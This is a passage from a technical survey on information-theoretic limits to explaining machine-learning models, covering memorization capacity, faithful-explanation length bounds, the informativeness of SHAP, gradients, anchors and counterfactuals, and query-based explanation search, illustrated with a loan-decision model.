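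Other networks are simple because they run a short stored program. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that writes out a stored program and runs it on a built-in simulator. Because the simulator is the same for every program, the network has low complexity if the stored program is short, however many weights the simulator uses.

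### How many bits a trained network holds

Researchers can't calculate a network's complexity, but they can bound it from below by training the network on random data. Such data have no pattern to learn, so the network can reproduce them only by storing them. If someone can recover a million random bits from the network, an exact description of the network must take about a million bits or more, because a much shorter description would compress the random bits, which can't be compressed.

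In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they trained models on increasing amounts of random data, memorization rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 1.5 billion parameters can memorize about 5.4 billion bits, while its file takes up 24 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits.

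Other experiments give lower figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, based on synthetic facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained a family of small transformers on random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 with a slightly different fit.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model. It found about 2 bits per parameter on one model. The true capacity may be higher, because training was short and the measure ignored sequences that the adapter had only partly learned.

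The highest of these figures is more than four times the lowest, so no single number applies to every network and task. They also estimate capacity, and a network trained on data with a strong pattern may hold much less than its capacity. The self-play network in the example has a complexity of at most 0.016 bits per parameter.

Compression gives a limit from the other side, because a compressed file and its decompressor together make a program for the network. Ordinary compression works poorly on networks. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, explain, the weights still contain random numbers from the start of training and noise from the training process. (A seed might regenerate all of this noise, but a compression program has no practical way to find the seed.)

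DeMoss and colleagues looked for the simplest set of weights whose loss, the error score that training minimizes, stayed within a chosen tolerance of the original network's. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. They then tracked the complexity of small networks as they learned tasks such as multiplication in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Complexity rose as the networks memorized the training examples, then fell as they learned a rule that also worked on new ones. Networks trained without regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated weights, stayed complex and never learned the rule.

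The number of parameters stayed fixed throughout this training, so a complexity measure based on parameter count, like Sarkar's, would have missed the change in complexity. But the simplified networks matched the originals only in average loss and could give different outputs, so the compressed sizes are upper limits for approximate copies, not for the exact networks. The main experiments also used a fairly loose tolerance of 1 unit of loss, although the rise and fall appeared at other tolerances too.

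### Adding the model's performance

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) derive a limit that depends on how well a model performs and how hard its task is. They treat an AI system as a program that receives an input x and returns an output y with probability Q(y | x). This definition covers models that use random numbers, such as language models and image generators, as well as models that always return the same output for a given input.

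Their definition of an explanation starts with an interpretation program, which they fix in advance. An explanation e of the system's behaviour on input x is completely faithful if this program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes. In binary, this means that for every output y and every level of precision k,

|Interpret(e, k, y) − Q(y | x)| < 2^−k

A weaker definition might require only that different behaviours have different explanations. Suzuki and Wang reject this because arbitrary serial numbers would then count as explanations. They also note that the definition can cover a model's inner workings if one counts the internal values as part of the output.

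The difficulty of a task here means its conditional complexity, C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that prints the right answer y when given the prompt x. If the task is to repeat the prompt, C is tiny even for a long prompt. Performance is measured by log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Lower log-perplexity is better. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 10 bits at 0.1%.

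For an explanation of |e| characters, each taking up to L bits, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where the constant c does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The proof builds a program that prints the right answer:

1. The program contains the explanation, which takes up to L|e| bits, and a marker of about 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) bits that shows where it ends.
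2. The interpretation program uses the explanation to calculate the model's probability for each possible output.
3. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, turns these probabilities into a code that gives likelier outputs shorter names. The right answer's name takes at most −log₂ Q(y | x) + 4 bits.
4. The program reads this name and prints the matching answer.

C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, so any program that does this must be at least that long. Adding up the parts gives the inequality, which also holds for averages over many prompts and answers.

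It follows that four conditions can't all hold together:

- The environment is complex, so the average of C(Y | X) is large.
- The model performs well, so its average log-perplexity is small.
- Every prompt has a completely faithful explanation.
- Those explanations are short.

Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma. They ultimately care whether people can understand the explanations, but understandability is hard to define, so they use shortness as a necessary condition for it.

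Slides from a talk by Suzuki and Wang illustrate how giving up one condition makes it possible to meet the others. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and complete explanation but performs badly. A chatbot whose task is to repeat the prompt performs perfectly and is easy to explain, because the task is simple. For a good general chatbot, the source code and weights are a completely faithful explanation but are far too long to read.

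For a numerical case, suppose the right answer is a random 1,000-bit code to which the prompt gives no clue, and the model gives it a probability of 50%. Leaving the constant c aside, an explanation of n bits must satisfy

n + 2 log₂(n + 1) ≥ 999

The smallest solution is 980 bits, or 140 characters of ASCII text at 7 bits each. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 2^−500, the minimum would be 483 bits. If that probability were 2^−1000, the same as for a blind guess, an empty explanation would satisfy the inequality.

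### How long an explanation the inequality requires

In the numerical case, the answer is about 143 characters long, slightly longer than the minimum explanation. A program can always print an answer by quoting it in full, so C(y | x) is never much more than the answer's length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than the answer, apart from a constant.

In the global version of the result, Suzuki and Wang argue that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation for any one prompt, up to a constant. On its own, this argument gives a minimum length no greater than that of the longest answer, so the same ceiling applies.

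Their Appendix A gives much larger numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. Someone reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. The record for memorizing pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. These figures show that nobody can read or memorize the weights, but not that every exact explanation must be as long as the weights. The theorem can't show this either, unless the model's answers are billions of bits long. When an answer is short enough for a person to read, the inequality allows an explanation no longer than that answer.

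The constant c weakens the result further. In the published proof, c is negative and includes −3 times the length of the interpretation program. If that program takes 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte), c is below −30,000, and the inequality holds for answers of up to roughly 4,300 characters, whatever the explanation. A program for interpreting explanations in everyday English would be far longer. The minimum of 140 characters therefore shows how the terms trade off, but is not a real limit for a chatbot.

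A small change to the proof gives a much stronger limit for global explanations. The program now prints the answers to many prompts instead of just one. It still needs only one copy of the explanation, but the combined complexity of the answers can keep growing. If a million prompts have unrelated 1,000-bit codes as their answers, and the model gives each right answer a probability of 50%, the explanation needs about 999 million bits, so the constant hardly matters.

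Ordinary facts can have the same effect. If a million people's dates of birth are spread evenly over a century, each takes about 15 bits to state and none helps to predict another. An exact explanation of a model that can reproduce them all must therefore contain about 15 million bits. The experiments with random data are a more extreme case. An exact explanation of a network with 1.5 billion parameters, filled to capacity with random data, needs at least 5.4 billion bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate, and would take well over a year to read.

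If the answers follow a pattern, their combined complexity may stay low however many there are. For example, the 800,000-bit script determines the self-play network's moves in every possible position. So the limit depends on whether the model's task is complex in this sense. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating this for real environments. They hypothesize that no short program can perform well at general text generation, because nothing performed well enough before large language models.

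The inequality can allow a short explanation even when answers are unpredictable. Suppose the right answer to every prompt is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses. Most such answers have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives each answer a probability of 2^−1000, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits and the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. In general, average log-perplexity is at least the conditional entropy H(Y | X). For a model that predicts as well as possible, the inequality therefore requires a long explanation only when expected complexity is much greater than this entropy.

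Suzuki and Wang prove in Proposition 7 that this excess can be arbitrarily large. Their example is an environment in which the right answer is always the same long random string. Its entropy is zero because the answer never varies, but its complexity is about the length of the string. The proof is correct, but the example is artificial, and the exact explanation is a copy of the string. The example does not show that the excess is large for conversations or images. Lemma 2 in the same paper implies that the excess can't be much larger than the description length of the environment's true probabilities for a typical prompt.

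Measuring the environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program for all its probabilities might seem more natural, but a simple model can perform well even in an environment that is complex by this measure. Appendix D shows this by taking a simple probability distribution and shifting a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that takes a very long program to describe. Any program for the new distribution must also be long, because comparing the two distributions reveals the second output. Yet a model that uses the original distribution performs almost perfectly in the new environment.

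The construction also shows how strict complete faithfulness is. If the tiny shift is in the model instead of the environment, every completely faithful explanation must be very long, even though the error in a short explanation that ignored the shift would be too small to notice. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't cover nearly faithful explanations, which they leave to future work.

The link between length and understanding is also disputable. A long explanation may be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang answer that a short program could replace it, so their theorem would rule out such an explanation too. A telephone directory is a harder case for them because it is long and has no pattern that would shorten it much, but people can use it easily by looking up one entry at a time.

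### Counting everything an explanation needs

An explanation can also seem shorter than it is because it leaves out things a reader needs to use it. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies standalone explanations, which must take inputs, produce outputs and be checkable without access to the original model.

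The paper defines the behaviour to be explained as a finite record of inputs and outputs. Any exact explanation that stands alone can be turned into a simulator that reproduces this record, so the explanation can be shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the record by at most a constant. The reasoning resembles Rao's one-step proof, except that inputs outside the record no longer matter.

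The length must include the whole package. Besides the visible rule, this may contain:

- decoders and adapters, which convert inputs and outputs to and from the terms that the explanation uses
- region selectors, which determine where a local explanation applies
- residual corrections for the cases that the rule gets wrong
- a certificate that allows someone to check the result.

Corrections alone can cancel the bits saved by a simpler explanation. Even with its fidelity given, the loan surrogate "approve if A and B" left a reader 9.1 bits short of identifying the model, and naming the surrogate's three exceptions takes exactly that many bits. For a reader who considers every table of decisions equally likely, the surrogate and its corrections therefore take as many bits as the full table.

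Corrections take fewer bits to describe when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features and a short rule is wrong on one input in 16. If the errors are scattered at random, listing them takes about 354,000 bits. If they are exactly the inputs on which four particular features have certain values, specifying those features and values takes only 17 bits. The rule has a fidelity of 93.75% in both cases, so fidelity doesn't show how many bits it would take to make the explanation exact.

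Decoders can be even larger. Suppose the explanation is that a network refuses a loan whenever a certain internal signal is strong. This explanation is short, but applying it to a new applicant means calculating the signal, which may require most of the network.

The paper concludes that local and approximate explanations save space only if the selector, the set of errors or the adapter is simple. Its experiments on various models found large gaps between an explanation's apparent size and its size with the omitted parts included. It recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger".

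Even a complete count of an explanation's length can't show that the explanation is as short as possible, because nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program. The count also depends on what the reader already has. For example, an auditor who can run the bank's credit model doesn't need a separate decoder, because the model can supply the internal signal.

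## What an explanation of one prediction reveals about the rest of the model

A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the bank's credit model or read its code. The applicant sees one decision and perhaps one explanation of it, and then wonders whether a slightly higher income would have helped, or whether someone with the same job but less debt would have got the loan. Both questions are about the model's outputs on other inputs. In a framework posted in August 2025 and revised on November 30, 2026, Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation of one prediction helps to answer any such question.

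### Ruling out candidate models

In this framework, the reader narrows a class G of plausible models twice. The prediction f(x₀) for an input x₀ leaves

G_predict = { g in G : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation then leaves

G_explain = { g in G_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀ as f }

For methods that allow several correct explanations of one prediction, the second condition is that the explanation the reader received is also correct for g.

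An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function in G_predict, but a non-trivial explanation can still be worthless. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a decision tree of depth three with continuous features, and the explanation is the gradient. A tree's output is constant between its cuts, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cut exactly at x₀. But for each of those trees, another tree with the cut moved slightly gives the same outputs on the other inputs the reader is likely to check.

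Günther and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and list every combination of outputs that the functions in G_predict could produce on it. Then make the same list for G_explain. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

Pr( the list for G_explain is shorter than the list for G_predict ) > 0

If an explanation is uninformative, every pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

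The loan model deals with only 16 kinds of applicant, so there are 32,768 possible models that approve the applicant with high income, low debt, no steady job and an earlier default. Only the lender's model gives the SHAP scores +0.349, +0.349, −0.068 and −0.068, so a reader who knew how SHAP works could in principle recover the whole model from those four numbers. This is not possible with continuous features, because a complicated model can treat two inputs differently however close together they are.

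### Gradients

Theorem 5.2 covers gradients. Suppose the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, and learns that its slope at x₀ is 2. Let g be any other differentiable function with the right output at x₀. With probability 1, a random sample of inputs doesn't include x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains no sampled inputs. We can change g inside that ball so that its slope at x₀ is 2. This doesn't change its outputs on the sample, so the explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs there.

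It doesn't help if the reader knows that slopes never exceed some limit. With one feature, the wiggle

(1/k) sin(k a (x − x₀))

changes the slope at x₀ by a, but it never changes the output by more than 1/k. With a large k and a factor that fades the wiggle out before the nearest sample point, one can give g almost any permitted slope at x₀ without disturbing the sample. Gradients are also uninformative for polynomials of unlimited degree, and for functions that always stay within some tiny distance of a straight line.

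The wiggle works only if the slope can change quickly. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then for every input y

f(y) ≥ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(y − x₀) − (β/2)‖y − x₀‖²

Suppose the slope is 2 in some direction and β is 10. A step of 0.1 in that direction must raise the output by at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and any step shorter than 0.4 must raise it. So the gradient is informative for this class, and also for polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients. An explanation can also be informative without a guarantee for the whole model if it includes a radius around x₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it.

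These results depend on what the reader knows about the model, which may be quite different from what the model is like. Even if a model is perfectly linear, its gradient is uninformative to a reader who thinks the model could be any differentiable function. Günther and colleagues begin with an informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple. Their proof is closer to showing that the reader must know the model is simple. A lender could therefore make an explanation more informative by adding a fact about the model, such as the depth of its decision tree.

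An explanation can also be uninformative because the reader already knows too much about the model. A reader who knows that the model is linear and knows all its slopes learns nothing from the gradient.

### SHAP scores

SHAP scores come from a value function. For a set J of features, let v(J) be the average output when the features in J keep their values from x₀ and the others vary at random. With d features, the score of feature j is

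Φ_j = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) )

where the sum runs over all sets J that don't contain j. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to fill in the other features. The observational version uses inputs that share the values in J, so it respects correlations between features. The interventional version breaks the link between the features in J and the rest. Günther and colleagues analyze the interventional version.

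Theorem 6.2 shows that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though, unlike a gradient, it averages over distant inputs. The scores at x₀ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that match x₀ exactly on at least one feature. When features are continuous, a random input has zero probability of such a match. A deep tree can therefore isolate each sample point in its own tiny box and give it any output, without changing the outputs on the matching inputs. Adjusting the output in one more box restores the average, so the scores stay the same.

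This theorem needs a small correction because Günther and colleagues define the trees' outputs as lying between −1 and 1. If a tree outputs 1 everywhere, its scores are all zero, which reveals that its average output is 1. Since 1 is also the maximum, the tree must output 1 on all inputs apart from a set with probability zero, so the explanation reveals practically the whole model. The proof in the appendix allows outputs of any size, which removes this exception.

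The theorem also applies to additive models, where each feature makes a separate contribution to the output. This is surprising because SHAP works perfectly on these models, giving each feature a score of exactly its contribution at x₀ minus its average contribution. But if the contribution of income is a tree of unlimited depth, knowing its value at $50,000 reveals nothing certain about its value at $50,001.

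Limiting the depth of the trees makes SHAP informative. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting a suitable sample requires all of them. No leaf is then left over for adjusting the average output, so knowing that average from the SHAP scores rules out some patterns of outputs.

Even for simple models, interventional scores can be uninformative if the data have a strong pattern. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal and the models are constant on each square of a coarse grid, with an average output of zero. The scores depend on squares where the two features differ, which contain no real inputs. A model can therefore have any outputs on real inputs and still produce the given scores.

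### Anchors and counterfactuals

Suppose a lender explains an approval with an anchor that has 95% precision, meaning that the model approves 95% of all applicants with incomes above $50,000. According to Theorem 7.1, this is uninformative if the model may be a tree of any depth, because the 5% of exceptions can be anywhere among those applicants. A deep tree can enclose each applicant in a sample in a box so small that all the boxes together contain less than 5% of the applicants the rule covers. The tree could then refuse everyone in the sample and still have the reported precision.

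An anchor with 100% precision allows no exceptions, so it is informative even for deep trees. If the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, anchors of any precision are informative, because the tree has too few leaves for arbitrary exceptions.

For counterfactuals, the result depends on whether the explanation gives the nearest input with a different decision or just any such input. Search programs usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Theorem 8.1 shows that a counterfactual without this guarantee is uninformative for deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions. The counterfactual gives the model's decision at one point, and functions in these classes can take any permitted values at any finite number of other points. Suppose a refused applicant learns that the model would have approved the same application with $5,000 less debt. If the applicant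 then pays off $6,000, the model may still refuse the application.

The nearest counterfactual is informative for all three classes because every input closer to x₀ must get the same decision as x₀. Otherwise, that closer input would be the counterfactual. This reasoning fails for the common shortcut of changing one feature at a time and reporting the smallest change that alters the decision. That search covers only the lines through x₀ along each feature, and a random input has zero probability of lying on one of them.

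More background knowledge can make other counterfactuals informative. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, positive scores mean approval, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the counterfactual has a score of 0.3, everyone within 0.15 of it must also be approved. To work this out, the reader needs to know both the score and the limit on its rate of change, whereas for a tree, a limit on depth is enough on its own.

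### More than one explanation

People sometimes collect many local explanations to try to understand the whole model. Theorem 10.1 extends the negative results to any finite number of explanations. A reader with 1,000 explained decisions knows 1,000 outputs, but the explanations add nothing more, because a flexible enough model can satisfy each one by changing its outputs in only a tiny part of the input space.

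Anchors with overlapping rules are an exception. Suppose one anchor shows that 75% of applicants with incomes above $50,000 are approved, and half of all applicants in that income group are under 40. If a second anchor shows that only 50% of this younger half are approved, then all of the older half must be approved. Two imprecise anchors can therefore be used to derive a perfectly precise one.

### Certainty is a demanding standard

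All these theorems are about what a reader can rule out with certainty. An explanation that doesn't allow this can still be a good guide. If the lender's figure of 95% is correct, an applicant drawn at random from those under the rule has a 95% chance of approval, whatever the model looks like. A reader who had thought approval and refusal equally likely gains 0.71 bits of information about that decision. The reader can't rule out that the model would refuse all of 20 applicants drawn at random from those under the rule, but the chance of that is about 10⁻²⁶.

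SHAP scores also reveal the model's average output, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. If a refusal counts as 0 and an approval as 1, a refused applicant whose scores add up to −0.4 can work out that the model approves 40% of applicants.

A gradient can help a reader who considers smooth models more likely, although it provides no probabilities by itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is linear and a 10% chance that it is so irregular that the slope at one point doesn't help predict nearby outputs. They also consider upward and downward slopes equally likely. If they learn that the slope for income is upward, their probability that a small increase in income would help rises from 50% to 95%. The gradient is still uninformative in the framework's sense because an irregular model remains possible. Günther and colleagues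 leave the study of reasoning with high probability instead of certainty to future research.

The framework also doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. If ten features each run from 0 to 1, inputs are spread evenly, and the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.1, the explanation counts as informative. Yet it determines the model's decision only within a ball that contains about one in four billion inputs. An anchor with 99% precision that covers half of all inputs would count as uninformative for deep trees. An earlier version of the paper used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, but an explanation's informativeness still depended only on whether it lowered the complexity, not by how much.

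The negative results apply most strongly where someone needs a guarantee, as in a legal dispute over a decision. They give much less reason to doubt that explanations can help people make good guesses. Günther and colleagues themselves accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code.

### How long a local explanation has to be

An explanation that only has to be accurate near one input might be much shorter than a global one. Rao claims an enormous saving. Theorem 3.15 concerns a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and an explanation that must be accurate to within δ everywhere in a ball of radius r around x₀. According to the theorem, the length required is at most of the order of

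log(Lr/δ)

When r is no more than δ/L, a very short explanation is indeed enough. The output can't change by more than Lr within the ball, so the single number f(x₀) is accurate to within δ throughout. (The formula isn't quite right even here. It falls to zero at r = δ/L, but the explanation still has to include the number.)

For larger balls, Rao divides the ball into about (Lr/δ)^d smaller regions and assigns a constant to each. The proof then describes a short program that finds the region containing an input and returns its constant. A short program can find the region, but returning the right constant generally requires storing all the constants. Rao counts this storage in Theorem 3.2, which covers the whole input space, but omits it from this proof.

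The earlier construction with peaks and dips shows how much the omission matters. With ten features, L = 1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the ball contains a cube with sides of about 0.316. Cutting each side into 15 parts gives 15¹⁰ cells, each with room for a peak or dip slightly more than 0.01 high. An explanation accurate to within 0.01 must distinguish every combination of peaks and dips, so some models need at least 15¹⁰ bits, or about 577 billion. Rao's logarithm is less than 6, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of features, so no fixed constant can make up for it.

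The theorem's argument therefore works only where one constant is enough, which in this example means within 0.01 of x₀. A short explanation can cover a larger region if the model's curvature is limited. If the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a linear formula based on the gradient has an error of at most r²/2 at distance r from x₀. This formula takes only 11 numbers and stays accurate to within 0.01 out to a distance of 0.14, about 14 times as far as the constant. Short formulas can't cover a larger region in this way when the model is both high-dimensional and sharply curved.

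### Attribution scores and simple questions

A reader may have only one specific question about a model, such as how income affects the predicted chance of default, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues treat each such question as a choice between hypotheses and ask whether attribution scores help to choose correctly.

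A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. In a linear method, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained. For classes of models as rich as neural networks, such methods may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the result applies to neural networks on real data.

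In a model with one feature, the only SHAP score is f(x₀) minus the average output. If the feature is income and the score is +0.3, the applicant's output is 0.3 above average. The score doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if income went up slightly, because either can happen in models with the same score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes the theorem to mean that linear models can't accurately capture complex ones, and considers this unsurprising. It proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But the model in the example has only one feature, so it is already additive, and the score fails because it leaves out the direction of change.

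Günther and colleagues cover more kinds of explanation, but Bilodeau and colleagues compare explanations with guessing instead of requiring certainty, so the Bilodeau result partly answers the objection that certainty is too strict a standard. That result still concerns what can go wrong in a rich class of models, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is useless for any particular model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that querying the model many times can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients once the question is clear. In the example, someone could run the model with a slightly higher income and see how the prediction changes.

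### Finding an explanation through queries

Many explanation programs already rely on queries. LIME and KernelSHAP, a program that estimates SHAP scores, choose random sets of features to hide and replace them with baseline values, such as zeros or averages. They run the model on each altered input, then fit a linear formula

Y ≈ Φ₀ + Z₁Φ₁ + … + Z_dΦ_d

where Y is the model's output and Z_j is 1 if feature j keeps its value and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficients Φ are the explanation. LIME commonly looks for a formula with only a few nonzero coefficients, while KernelSHAP estimates all of them.

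A good explanation may exist even if a limited number of queries can't find it. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, April 2026) treats the search as communication over a noisy line, with the unknown explanation as the message. If the explanation takes H bits to specify and each query supplies at most C bits about it, finding it without error takes at least H/C queries.

The next table assumes that every query supplies 0.5 bits. When the noise is Gaussian, a query supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + s/n) bits, where s is the variance of the signal and n is the variance of the noise. The limit is 0.5 bits when s and n are equal.

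| What the explanation specifies | Bits | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Which 5 of 100 features matter | 26.2 | 53 |
| Which 5 of 1,000 features matter | 42.9 | 86 |
| The scores of all 100 features, each to one of 100 levels | 664 | 1,329 |

Choosing from ten times as many features adds only 33 queries, but asking for every score requires far more. By Fano's inequality, accepting a 5% risk of naming the wrong set lowers the first minimum only from 53 queries to 50.

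For long series of queries, Karakaya and Ercetin state a stronger limit, which they adapt from a theorem that Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1957. If the explanation requires more bits per query than the queries can supply, the chance of error after T queries is at least

1 − e^(−AT)

for some positive constant A. The error therefore approaches 100%. Fano's inequality alone would guarantee only about 50% when the queries supply half the necessary information.

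The proof lets the choice of which features to hide depend on the correct explanation, but then mistakenly drops a term that measures how much this choice reveals. A program with access to the correct explanation could hide every irrelevant feature, and anyone who saw which features it hid could then work out the explanation. The term is zero if the program chooses which features to hide without access to the explanation, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, so this step is easy to repair.

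The second theorem has a more serious fault. It states that the best possible method succeeds whenever the explanation requires fewer bits per query than the capacity C, but C includes information about how strongly a feature matters as well as which feature it is. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 features matters, its coefficient follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. Identifying the feature takes 9.97 bits, and one query can supply that many, so one query would seem to be enough. But no method can tell apart two features that are shown and hidden in the same pattern across queries, and nine queries allow only 512 patterns, so at least ten queries are needed. If the number of features grows as 2^(5T), where T is the number of queries, the theorem predicts success for large T, but there are only 2^T patterns, so almost every feature shares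 its pattern with many others.

### What the query experiments show

Karakaya and Ercetin first tested their limits on simulated linear models with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. A method that tried every pair began to succeed at about the point where the queries provided an estimated 6 bits of information. Lasso, the regression LIME commonly uses, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed more still. In this experiment, the standard methods failed at some query counts even though the data contained enough information to identify the pair.

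In another experiment, researchers divided a photograph of an astronaut into patches and built a simple artificial model that added up the brightness of the face, plus some noise. They then tried to locate the face by querying the model 300 times with random patches hidden. The map they got matched the face closely when there were well under 150 patches. The match became much worse as the number of patches approached 300, and then collapsed. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, the face was recognizable when the photograph was divided into about 60 patches, but not when it was divided into about 10,000 pixels.

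Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the collapse to the growing number of bits in the explanation. That may be part of the reason, but they describe fitting a linear formula by ridge regression in this experiment. With more patches than queries, such a formula has more unknown coefficients than equations, so one would expect trouble near 300 patches from the method alone. The number of bits may also grow slowly, since choosing 10 patches out of 150 takes about 50 bits and choosing 10 out of 300 takes about 60. In a second series of tests with Lasso, the match did deteriorate when the bits required exceeded the estimated information from the queries. This is better evidence for their account, but it comes from one photograph and an artificial model.

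### Curvature is not random noise

Real models are rarely linear, so a linear formula leaves errors even when the model is deterministic. Karakaya and Ercetin treat these errors as Gaussian noise. They justify this as a worst case, since Gaussian noise reduces capacity the most for a given strength, and they note that it gives a lower bound on the capacity. But an impossibility claim needs an upper bound, because a query shown to supply at least 0.5 bits might still supply 5.

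They also ran an experiment with curvature and no random noise. The simulated model's output was

Y = Z·Φ + α ZᵀQZ

where Q is a fixed table of interactions between features and α sets their strength. As the interactions grew stronger, both regression methods made errors that did not disappear even when the linear part of the output was fairly strong. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret this as a sign that the queries no longer carried enough information.

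But the experiment doesn't support that interpretation. Q is fixed, so anyone who knows it and knows which features a query hid can calculate the interaction term and subtract it, leaving exactly the output of a linear model. The queries therefore carry as much information about Φ when interactions are strong as when there are none. The errors come from fitting a linear formula to a model that isn't linear.

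The search is harder if Q is unknown, but it can still succeed. A query that shows only one feature can't trigger an interaction between two. So if Q contains only interactions between different features, d such queries reveal every coefficient exactly, however large α is. This may take more queries than the experiment allowed, since it always used fewer queries than features.

Treating curvature as noise can still help predict when LIME or KernelSHAP will give unstable results, because both fit linear formulas. But it can't show that every method must fail. For example, no linear formula reproduces the loan model's decisions, because they depend on combinations of features, yet 16 queries are enough to recover the model completely.

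## Information a limited reader can use

An auditor who holds a copy of a bank's credit model can in principle work out every decision it will ever make. Let F be the model, X an applicant's details and Y the decision. F and X together determine Y, so no explanation E can reduce the auditor's uncertainty about the decision:

I(Y; E | X, F) = 0 bits

Auditors with full access to a model still ask for explanations, with good reason. Mutual information measures what a reader could infer with unlimited time and skill. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats a large group of applicants would have to run it on all of them and find the pattern in the results. An explanation can save that work.

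### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a restricted one. They start from a family V of predictors, which are the methods of prediction available to this reader. Each predictor f takes some evidence x, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

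H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Usable information is the amount by which the evidence lowers this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear formulas with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance in Y that a linear regression explains. It is never negative, because the definition requires that the reader can always ignore the evidence.

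Suppose a reader of the loan model's files can take in only one yes/no entry per applicant. Any one of the four facts gives this reader 0.106 bits about the decision. Now a clerk adds a fifth entry, "high income and low debt". The clerk computed it from the other four, so the file as a whole still holds 0.989 bits about the decision. But the reader can now look at the fifth entry and get 0.380 bits. (If the clerk had written down the decision itself, the reader would get all 0.989 bits, so this measure doesn't rule out circular explanations either.)

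Unlike mutual information, the usable information that X gives about Y can differ from what Y gives about X. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard. A reader with limited computing time can therefore work out the product from the primes but learn almost nothing about the primes from the product.

### What decryption adds

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with RSA, a widely used encryption method. Anyone may know the public key, which scrambles a message. The private key, which unscrambles it, can be worked out from the public key, but only by factoring a very large number.

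Suppose a general uses a public key to encrypt either "attack" or "wait", chosen with equal probability, and adds random padding so that nobody can test a guess by encrypting it. The encrypted message contains 1 bit of information about the order for a reader with unlimited computing power, but practically 0 bits for a reader who knows English but can't factor large numbers. Decryption raises the usable information for the second reader from about 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along. The private key adds no Shannon information for someone who has the public key, just as an explanation adds none for someone who has the model.

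The data processing inequality therefore limits how much information about the model an explanation can contain, but not how much the explanation can help such a reader. If a program writes an explanation after seeing only 1,000 yes/no decisions, the explanation carries at most 1,000 bits about the model, however clear it is.

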